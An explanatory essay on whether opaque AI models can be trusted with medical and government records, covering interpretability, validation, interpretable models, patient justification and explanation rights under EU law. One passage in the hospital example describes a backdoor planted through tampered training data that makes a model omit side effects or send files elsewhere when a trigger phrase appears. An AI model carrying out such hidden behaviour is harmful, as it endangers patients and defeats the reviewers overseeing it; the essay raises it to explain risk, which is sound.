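# Opaque AI systems and sensitive government or medical data: whether they can be trusted with it, and what assurance could replace understanding

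## What opacity means, and what sensitive data requires

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Engineers and lawyers call such a model a black box. The large language models that draft letters, summarise documents and write software are black boxes, and so are many of the systems that help doctors read scans. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in a passage reprinted in Velocity Eleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. But Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives steam engines as a precedent, since people knew they worked long before thermodynamics explained why.

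Hospitals and government agencies hold sensitive records such as diagnoses, tax returns and asylum claims. Some people conclude that a model nobody understands should not handle such data. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reports that some experts have recommended banning black boxes wherever the stakes are high. Others answer that testing, audits and technical limits on what a model can access will establish safety without that understanding. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because people use "black box" for several different complaints and "safe" to mean protected from several different dangers.

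### How training differs from programming

A programmer who writes a payroll program settles every step in advance. If hours beyond forty earn time and a half, some line of the program contains that rule, and anyone who reads the language can find the line and check it. A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI, contains no such line. Its building blocks are simple arithmetic units, which sit in layers, and each unit does the same small sum:

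output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are numbers from the previous layer. The w's are weights, which set how much each of those numbers counts, b is a constant, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Language models also have components that relate distant words to each other, and these use weights too. The numbers going in represent tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the numbers coming out are probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

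Nobody chooses the weights. They begin as random values. A training program then feeds in a stretch of text, measures how far the network's probabilities fell from the token that really came next (call that error L), and works out for every weight which direction would have made L smaller. It moves each weight a small step that way, where η sets the size of the step:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

After enough rounds of this, the network produces fluent prose, though nobody has written down a rule of grammar or medicine. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020), written for the PHG Foundation, a health-policy charity in Cambridge, distinguishes the learning algorithm from the model. People write the algorithm and can read it, and running it on data produces the model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog in 2022, made the same distinction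 in programming terms, describing a dataset and a rough skeleton of a network as the source code that training compiles into the finished product.

The part of a language model that people write can be very short. In February 2026, Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete program for training and running a small language model in 200 lines of Python. "Everything else is just efficiency", Karpathy wrote. Someone who reads all 200 lines will learn how the program adjusts and multiplies the weights, but not whether a model built this way will leave drug allergies out of a medical summary, because that depends on the values of the weights. If a large model's weights are published too, outsiders get a file of billions of numbers. They can run the model on their own machines and test it as much as they like, which is useful, but they can't read it as they would read the payroll program.

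Researchers have tried to work out what a network's parts do, an effort called mechanistic interpretability. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a lay history of it. Whoever runs the network can see every unit (or neuron), every connection, and which neurons become active on a given question. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron for each concept but did not. From 2023, researchers instead mapped combinations of neurons to concepts. This had some early success, but then different teams mapping the same model produced different maps.

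In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had given up on single neurons too soon. The most famous neuron thought to mix unrelated concepts responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars in an image model. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 are estimated to have one main meaning, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in an open model pushes the output towards "John" both for the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John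 the Ripper.

So researchers can now partly read the inside of a network, but labeling each part does not explain each output. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to Cammarata's essay that a neuron with an innocent meaning could still contribute to something else when it fires together with others, so a complete picture is hard to guarantee. Nobody can yet say, in general, why a large model gave a particular output for a particular input.

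### Secrecy, expertise and size

Much of what people call a black box is opaque for reasons other than the nature of machine learning. Ordish and Hall use a typology that Jenna Burrell published in 2016, which separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's technical illiteracy, and machine learning itself. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) uses the same division and adds that regulation can reduce secrecy and education can reduce illiteracy, while the third kind of opacity is inherent in the method.

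Secrecy can do great harm even when nothing about the model prevents disclosure. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone describes nH Predict, a tool the American insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Reporters at STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to a lawsuit, roughly nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. The insurer could have disclosed all these figures without anyone needing to look inside the model. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce policies, training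 materials and information about how its internal AI review board worked.

Cofone concludes from this that opacity "isn't a fact about technology" and is a problem of governance. That seems right for nH Predict, but as a general claim it is hard to reconcile with Cofone's own concession that engineers often cannot say why a specific input produced a specific output. In those cases, a court could still order a company to hand over its error rates, but it couldn't obtain an explanation because none exists.

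Some participants in the PHG Foundation's roundtables disliked the term "black box" because, they said, every model is interpretable in principle to an observer with enough expertise and information. They are correct in one sense, since a computer can print every multiplication that led to a given word. But the printout would run to billions of lines, and a doctor would not recognise anything in it as a reason.

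Opacity is also different from complexity. A hospital's billing system may have millions of lines of code, more than any engineer will ever read, but an engineer can still trace why it rejected an invoice by following one named function to the next, because a person wrote each function for a purpose. A model's weights have no such names. Simple models can mislead as well. Ordish and Hall borrow an example about house prices, in which a formula gives the number of rooms a negative weight. The formula already counts floor area, so the weight reflects the effect of fitting more rooms into the same space, which lowers the price in a market that likes large rooms. A reader can see the whole formula and still misread that weight. They also cite the legal scholar Nicholson Price for a case where the obscurity lies in the disease, because the relationship a model has found can be stated but the biology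 behind it is too complicated for anyone to understand.

### Training opacity and inference opacity

Opacity that does not come from secrecy or ignorance has two parts, a distinction Hatherley and colleagues take from the AI researcher Anders Søgaard. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training opacity when they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights.

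Inference opacity and training opacity have different causes. Inference opacity comes from size, since a model has more weights than a person can hold in short-term memory. A model simple enough in form for a person to follow is called interpretable. A decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, is easy to follow with six branches and impossible to follow with a million. Training opacity arises because a model learns in small steps, each starting where the last one ended. Training the same network on the same documents in a different order produces different weights. So a model with only two weights can be transparent in use even though nobody can say which of its thousands of training cases gave those weights their values.

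Inference opacity and training opacity raise separate questions for an institution. A doctor who asks why a summary left out a patient's kidney disease faces inference opacity. A data protection officer who asks what difference one patient's file made to a model faces training opacity, and would face it even if every output came with a perfect explanation. Ordish and Hall warn that before people demand understanding, they should decide whether they want to understand how the learning method works, how the whole model behaves, or what mattered in one particular case. Developers can usually describe the method, but nobody can understand the whole of a large model. Most explanation tools address individual cases.

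### Four ways a model can meet a record

"Giving patient data to an AI" can mean four different things. In the first, a developer trains a model on the records, which help set its weights. The weights may retain some of the records' content in a form that others can recover, even though the model doesn't contain the files. No one can delete a patient's data from the weights the way they would delete a row from a table.

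A model can also read a record to answer a single request, which leaves its weights unchanged. In Karpathy's 200-line program, training and text generation are separate loops, and only the training loop changes the weights. Contrary to common belief, typing something into a chatbot does not itself train the model, but the company can save the text and train on it later.

Ordinary software stores the text in a log of requests, a history of conversations, or a searchable index from which the system pulls passages for later questions. Engineers can inspect that software line by line. Lastly, the model may use tools to act on records. Its output then includes commands that other programs carry out, such as opening a second file, amending a prescription or sending a message, so a mistake can have direct effects beyond the text. How far those effects can spread depends on the permissions people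 have granted, which can be inspected even if no one understands how the model works.

### A hospital group with ten million records

Suppose a hospital group wants a language model to summarise 10 million patient records a year, so that clinicians can read one page instead of ninety. At two minutes each, checking the summaries against the records would take about 330,000 hours a year, or full-time work for around 200 people. The group will have to trust most summaries without checking them. It needs the output to be correct, the data to stay confidential, the model to be free of hidden functions, and the people affected to be able to get an explanation.

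Correct output means that a summary contains nothing false and omits nothing that matters. If a system writes 10 million summaries a year and one in a thousand omits a drug allergy, that is 10,000 faulty summaries, and they may cluster, for example among patients from a clinic that uses an unusual template. Opacity doesn't stop staff from comparing a sample of summaries with the full records and counting the errors, but it does stop them from working out from the weights where the next errors will fall. Readable systems fail too. Zhang and Zhang describe an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money had been spent on Black patients' care, it rated them as healthier than they were. A simple formula based on the same measure would have had the same flaw, though a reader might have caught it sooner.

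Confidentiality can fail even when every summary is accurate. The supplier might keep copies of the records in its logs, or a fault in the index might put one patient's HIV status into another patient's summary. If the group had trained the model on old files to improve its style, a stranger with the right prompt might extract part of one. The first two are ordinary security failures, and an interpretable model would leak just as badly. Opacity is an obstacle only in the third case, because nobody can inspect the weights to see whose details they contain.

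A hidden function, or backdoor, is behaviour built or trained into a model that appears only under certain conditions and is unknown to the user. For example, someone who tampered with the training data could make a model omit a particular drug's side effects from its summary whenever a certain phrase appears in the notes. If the model has tools, the same phrase might cause it to send the file elsewhere. Opacity is most harmful here because a reviewer can't search a model's weights for a suspicious branch, as they could in written software, and a sample of summaries will look fine unless the phrase happens to appear in the notes used. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involves a related fear about what a supplier could do to a model it controls.

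The patient may also be owed an explanation. Suppose a model's summary omits a fall, and a consultant who relies on it turns down a referral. If the patient asks why, the consultant can give a medical reason and open the full record to see what was missing, but neither the consultant nor the supplier can say why the model left out the fall. That gap in the explanation is tolerable, or at least familiar, while a clinician makes the decision and has the record available. The gap would grow if the group started using the summaries to decide who gets a rehabilitation bed, as UnitedHealth used its predictions, because the model's output would then be most of the reason for the decision.

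Hatherley and colleagues similarly deny that the black box problem is one problem with one solution. They cite three worries that the philosopher Maya Krishnan identified: whether a clinician is justified in accepting an output, whether anyone can detect bias in it, and how to resolve a conflict between a clinician's judgment and the output. They argue that information about the system's reliability can help with the first, even if the model remains a black box. The third is easier to resolve for a summary than for a prediction, because a doctor can check a summary against the patient's notes but has no such record for checking a forecast of a stroke next year.

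The group could ask for evidence from validation and behavioural testing. Validation measures how well a system performs its intended task on data or patients not used to build it. External validation does the same at a new site, such as a hospital in another region with different record software. Behavioural testing means giving the system chosen inputs and judging its outputs or actions without looking inside, for instance by planting a contradictory allergy note in a made-up record. Neither can establish for certain what will happen in use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Computer Weekly quotes it, warns that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

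An audit is an examination of the system, its data and its operator against stated criteria, by someone other than the builders. It can cover things that testing the model would not reveal, such as who can open the logs. Assurance is a broader term, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The claim has to include the use, because evidence good enough for a system that writes one-page summaries for a doctor to read beside the full record would not be good enough for a system that amends the record itself.

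## The case for using only models people can understand

A hospital or government agency could ask whether it needs an opaque model before it asks for evidence about one. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit rarely require one. She wants people to use machine learning to build interpretable models, such as a short list of rules or a score that a doctor can add up on paper.

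People often combine Rudin's argument with the argument that anyone affected by a decision deserves reasons for it. Rudin mainly wants to prevent mistakes, so her case depends on how accurate readable models are. The second argument would apply even if an opaque model never made a mistake.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin writes the goal as an optimisation problem. From all the models of some readable type, a program picks the one with the lowest value of

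(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that rule cuts errors by at least one percentage point. Using records from Broward County, Florida, one such program produced a model of who will face arrest within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these three rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information.

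The short model also has practical advantages. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and two people with the same history may get different scores. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already reflects a violent crime. Anyone can see what the short model's three rules leave out. Rudin adds that the company selling the score loses nothing when a typing error keeps someone in prison for years.

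COMPAS is weak evidence against complex models, though, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts could have the same accuracy without the secrecy, but not that a simple model can match a complex one.

Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. She helped predict grid failures from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But the readable models let the team spot errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin argues that in such projects, readability improves accuracy rather than reducing it. She also rejects the common compromise of keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation, because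 an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make it unnecessary.

Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were at the same task. Neither rule bans black boxes outright. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed one, but allowed that one might exist. She also conceded that interpretable models can take more computing and expert time to build, but argued that a flawed model would cost more.

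### What the pneumonia models learned about asthma

The best-known example of people catching a dangerous error because they could read a model comes from a mid-1990s research project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each factor one weight. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

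The researchers also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana added in slides from a later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), that people with asthma often seek care sooner. So the records showed how patients fared after treatment, but the hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without it.

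A network that had learned this pattern would have scored asthmatic patients as low risk, and a hospital using it might have sent them home, away from the intensive care that had kept their death rate low. A standard accuracy test would not have caught the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same care and rating them as low risk would have been correct. Fixing the model could even have lowered its test score.

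No patient was harmed, because the researchers never put the network into use. They inferred that it had learned the asthma pattern, since the rule-based method had found it. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

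Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model. It calculates a risk score by adding up separate terms:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for a single factor such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of factors. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). About one patient in ten died, which gives a baseline of roughly −2.2. If asthma contributed −0.3 (an invented figure), it would lower an average patient's predicted risk from 10% to about 7.6%. Because the model adds the asthma term to the rest, a doctor can look at that term alone, set it to zero or redraw it.

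The new model had 56 terms, and it found the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for the same reason. The 1990s project had missed both patterns. The curve for heart rate looked so odd that the team checked the records and found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

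None of this reduced accuracy. The readable model's AUC was 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. However, the comparison did not include a new neural network. It also used the data set on which the old networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02, not the one on which they had led by 0.09.

Readability has limits as well. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the same method produced a model with more than 4,000 terms. The team showed the six largest terms for each of three patients instead of trying to go through them all. Someone noticed the asthma rule because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a reader might well accept a model that had the wrong sign on an obscure blood test.

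The advantage of a readable model is that people can spot errors in it that nobody has thought to test for. Someone who already suspects the asthma problem can also find it in a black box, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the scores.

### How much accuracy readable models cost

Peterson, McGrath and Cavanaugh (2024), in *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box Counterparts?*, compared methods on 110 public data sets, 69 with a yes-or-no outcome to predict and 41 with a number. They trained each method on about 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest, mostly with the default settings of popular software.

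Their own readable method, the sparsity-ranked lasso, fits a weighted sum of factors. It may also use squares of factors and products of pairs. It picks the weights β that minimise

(squared prediction errors) + λ Σ wⱼ|βⱼ|

The second part adds a penalty wⱼ for every weight that isn't zero, and this penalty is higher for the squares and products. So a complicated term enters the model only if the data strongly support it.

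| Method | Within 5% of the best, numbers | Within 5% of the best, yes/no | Average R², numbers | Average AUC, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-ranked lasso (readable) | 61.5% | 78.8% | 68.2 | 85.9 |
| Random forests | 59.0% | 69.7% | 72.0 | 85.1 |
| Boosted trees | 46.2% | 71.2% | 68.7 | 85.3 |
| Neural networks | 35.9% | 56.1% | 54.0 | 83.4 |
| Support vector machines | 35.9% | 18.2% | 61.2 | 73.3 |

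R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, and the table gives both scores out of 100. The readable method came close to the best result more often than any of the black-box methods, and its average scores did not differ significantly from those of random forests or boosted trees. But in more than a third of the tasks that involved predicting a number, it scored more than 5% below the best method. A hospital would want to know in advance whether its task was one of these.

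Some of the failures were large. On a data set about sleep apnoea, the readable method's R² was 0.38, compared with 0.96 for the random forest. Peterson and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting that discarded every product of factors. After they changed it, the readable method did nearly as well as the opaque ones. On another data set, which they think someone built to defeat simple models, the right answer depended on whether the sum of five particular yes-or-no factors was odd or even. The readable method did no better than guessing, while a neural network's AUC was 0.99.

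The data sets were also small, averaging 856 cases and ten factors. The study excluded any with more than 50 factors or with 10,000 or more cases. According to the paper, its results don't extend to massive data sets, where black boxes are supposed to do best, and newer opaque methods would probably beat the popular ones tested.

Later work compared readable models with stronger opaque ones. *TT-Sparse* (2026) introduced a method that produces small sets of rules and tested it on 28 data sets. On seven of the 14 with yes-or-no outcomes, the method was competitive with TabM, a leading neural network for tables of data. *XNNTab* (2025) presented a readable neural network that matched the black boxes on some data sets and fell slightly behind the best of them on others. In medicine, Peterson and colleagues cite Christodoulou and colleagues' review of 71 studies, in which logistic regression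 did as well on average as the opaque methods.

Rudin and several co-authors gave a possible reason in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). For many data sets, a large number of quite different models fit about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. If so many good models exist, some are likely to be simple. Finding one can take a while, though. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets and found that those built to give the most compact models took significantly longer to train.

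Rudin seems right about tables of meaningful facts such as age, blood pressure and number of arrests. Hospitals and agencies that want to score people from such a table should try a readable model first, and anyone selling them a black box should have to show how much less accurate the readable model would be.

### Records written in prose

Much of a hospital's information about a patient is in doctors' letters and nurses' notes rather than tables. The important fact may be a sentence on page 60 saying that the daughter has noticed her father getting confused at night. Rudin's strongest claim does not cover such text, because she limited it to structured data with meaningful features. She also accepted that deep learning has large advantages in analysing images, although she argued that researchers can build some interpretability into those models too.

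No interpretable model can yet do what a language model does with free text. A list of rules can flag the word "confused", but it can't read ninety pages and write a one-page summary that a doctor would accept as fair. Rudin's stronger rule would therefore still let the hospital group in the earlier example use a language model for its summaries, because no interpretable model performs as well. A ban on all opaque models would prevent this, and the staff would go back to working from the full records, which they would probably skim.

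The group could still divide the work between an opaque model and a readable one. Caruana's team turned information from doctors' notes into separate factors in its readmission model. A hospital could have a language model fill in a table from the notes, linking each entry to the sentence it came from, and have a readable model calculate the risk. The language model would remain opaque, but a nurse could check any entry in seconds. This would work for a risk score but be less useful for a summary, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to mention.

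### Whether a less accurate model can be better for patients

A readable model may be less accurate than an opaque one, and the philosopher Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine a "lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that patients benefit from what doctors do with a model's output, not from its accuracy alone. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Studies of "algorithm aversion" have found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they are experts in the field, have seen it make a mistake or think it is opaque.

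A readable model could lead to better decisions than a more accurate black box if doctors follow it more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors alone are right 80% of the time, a black box is right 92% of the time, and doctors follow it in 60% of cases. If those cases are typical, doctors will be right 87.2% of the time overall. With a readable model that is right 88% of the time and that they follow in 95% of cases, they would be right 87.6% of the time, which is only slightly better. If training persuaded doctors to follow the black box in 70% of cases, they would be right 88.4% of the time, more often than with the readable model.

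Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that doctors don't always want maximum accuracy. They cite a study in which some pathologists expected an AI tool only to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then examine themselves. They also argue that developers have a reason to cater to the preference for readable systems even if it is a prejudice, since a tool has no benefit if nobody uses it.

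Their argument is sound but incomplete, because they don't cite a trial in which patients did better with a less accurate but understandable system. They point out that even the most accurate medical AI lacks evidence of benefit to patients, but the same objection applies to understandable systems. They conclude that greater accuracy isn't enough to settle the choice, not that hospitals should reject black boxes. A hospital could settle it by measuring how doctors and patients fare with each system.

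### What patients are owed

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine a patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor thinks chemotherapy would suit her better than palliative care. But an algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted years of life recommends palliative care, and studies show that its recommendations are better on average than doctors' unaided judgment. The doctor follows the recommendation, although nobody can tell Alice why the algorithm made it.

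The algorithm may be right, perhaps because chemotherapy would not keep Alice alive for six months or would cause her more pain than she could bear. But the algorithm may also have given no weight to the birth, which matters more to her than anything else. Because Alice can't find out, she can't judge whether the recommendation fits her values. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the doctor is being paternalistic if he simply defers to the algorithm, and gets no use from it if he ignores it.

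They don't think reliability would solve this. Suppose the doctor, who had known a patient for thirty years, said, "Trust me, this is best for you." The patient might have every reason to believe him, and the doctor might be right, but he would still be making a decision that belonged to the patient.

They think that transparency gives patients the wrong kind of information, so they don't recommend readable models. If Alice could see every weight in the algorithm, she would know how it had reached its answer, but not whether the answer was right for her. They propose adding a second AI system that offers possible justifications, for instance that chemotherapy would give Alice six more months but cause moderate discomfort. The doctor checks this against the medical facts, Alice says she would gladly accept the discomfort, and she and the doctor choose chemotherapy. The justification doesn't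 have to match what went on inside the first system, because its purpose is to help Alice and her doctor decide.

The example works best for choices that depend on values. When a hospital uses AI to detect a fracture, a patient has less need to check the output against her priorities, though she may still want to know why her doctor believes it.

### Due process in government decisions

People can usually refuse a doctor's advice, but not a decision by a court or a benefits office. In the United States, the constitutional right to due process generally requires the government to give people notice and a fair chance to object when it takes away their liberty, benefits or public job. To object, people need to know what they are objecting to, so some have asked courts to make agencies reveal how their scoring systems work.

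Court challenges to secret scoring methods have had mixed results. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis, even though the company that developed COMPAS kept its method secret. The court told judges not to treat such scores as decisive and required written warnings about their limits. The next year, a federal judge in Houston let teachers take a due process claim to trial. Their school district had rated them with a private company's secret formula and could dismiss them over a poor rating. The teachers had no way to check whether their scores were correct.

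Rudin points out that a clerk's typing error can lead to different bail decisions for two identical defendants, which some people regard as procedurally unfair. Defendants or teachers with access to the system and to their own data could correct such an error and run the calculation again, even if the model were an unreadable neural network. A readable model would also let them argue that the calculation itself was unreasonable, for example because it punished people for where they lived.

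### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European law is more specific. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions such as the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The credit company told CK little more than that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

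According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court instead requires a company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

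So whether a model is readable doesn't by itself determine whether its use complies with the law. A company can rerun a neural network with a higher income for the customer and report that the customer would have passed. Describing the principles the network "actually applied" seems harder, since nobody knows what they are.

The right to this information covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies can't easily escape it by having someone else make the final decision. The Court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The GDPR is stricter about health data, allowing fully automated decisions based on it only with the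 person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, the organisation must add suitable safeguards.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024) goes further in one respect, because it also applies when a person makes the decision with an AI system's help. Anyone who suffers a serious adverse effect can demand that the deployer, the organisation using the system, clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing claims for public benefits or asylum. Article 86 doesn't cover diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since that software comes under a different annex.

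It is less clear when people can start using the right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect a few days earlier and delayed most duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, as White & Case report in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, doesn't list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, so the right has formally applied since August. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the delayed provisions. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

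### When an organisation refuses to disclose

A dispute over an algorithm may depend little on the technology. One example is the lawsuit over nH Predict, UnitedHealth's tool for predicting recovery times. The company called the tool "care-support", but patients lost coverage for care that their own doctors considered necessary. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims and let others proceed, including one for breach of contract. The insurance documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The patients argued that an algorithm had made them instead, a claim that would be the same if nH Predict were a three-line formula.

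The lawsuit's figures on appeals also show what people could learn from disclosure. By those figures, patients appealed fewer than 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18 of those appeals. The other 9,980 or so denials may have been better founded, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but nobody outside the company could tell. An independent review of a few hundred randomly chosen denials would have given a much better estimate of how many were wrong, without anyone examining the model.

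Cofone notes that the court's March 2026 order required certain documents to be given to certain parties under set conditions, but did not require the source code. He suggests that the public could see how many people a system approves and rejects, while auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements examine the code. He argues that people can game a system they understand, as companies often fear, only if they can easily change what it measures and don't truly improve their position by doing so. For example, a patient recovering from a broken hip can't do much to game a prediction about her recovery.

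The American government has since begun its own experiment with AI in coverage decisions. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services started a six-year pilot called WISeR in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some knee operations, before traditional Medicare pays for them. The agency requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse a request. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves on care they find inappropriate.

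That payment scheme gives the companies a reason to refuse too much, even if their models are perfectly readable. To find out whether they do, the agency would need to publish each company's refusal rate, how often appeals succeed, and how long its clinicians spend on each refusal. The time matters because a clinician who signs off hundreds of refusals a day technically satisfies the rule but isn't really making the decisions.

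### Reasons from the institution

Defenders of opaque models can agree that people deserve reasons but deny that the model must supply them. Nobody can inspect a benefits officer's brain either, but when the officer refuses a claim, the claimant receives a letter that sets out the rule, the facts and the evidence. A tribunal can check that letter against the file. An officer who uses AI could write the same kind of letter. Article 86 fits this view because it puts the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. Muralidharan and colleagues similarly argue that a patient needs a valid chain of reasoning for the recommendation, even if the algorithm never followed it.

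The danger is that an organisation could always accept the model's answer and then write a letter giving respectable reasons for it. Those reasons matter only if a member of staff looks for them before the decision is final and can decide differently if they are poor. The consultant in the earlier example can open the full record, notice the missing fall and change her mind. Staff like UnitedHealth's, who are ordered to stay within 1% of a prediction, can't do that, and any reason they give other than the prediction is not the real one.

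When the output is a forecast, even an honest staff member may have no independent reasons to give for it. A nurse can explain why a patient needs rehabilitation, but probably not why she needs 17 days rather than 25. If an opaque model supplied the number, the insurer can only say that the model has usually been right about similar patients. A readable model could show that her age added four days and living alone added three, and the patient could reply that her son has just moved in.

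## The case that validation is enough

People who defend opaque models think that tested results justify relying on a model, and that the more accurate and reliable a tool proves, the less anyone needs it explained. On this view, an insurer that can only say its model has usually been right about similar patients may already have given the best reason there is. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this position the "Validation View" and its rival the "Explanation View". The Validation View is mainly about whether outputs are correct, not whether data stays confidential.

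### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019 by comparing medicine with engineering. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers know which forces matter and can calculate how a design will behave under load. London thinks medicine has rarely worked this way, although people who want explainable medical AI assume that it does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it helps remains uncertain.

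Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Another mistaken theory led doctors to treat late-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant. Researchers also gave high-dose beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped the trial early because those who took it were getting more lung cancer, and dying more often, than those who didn't.

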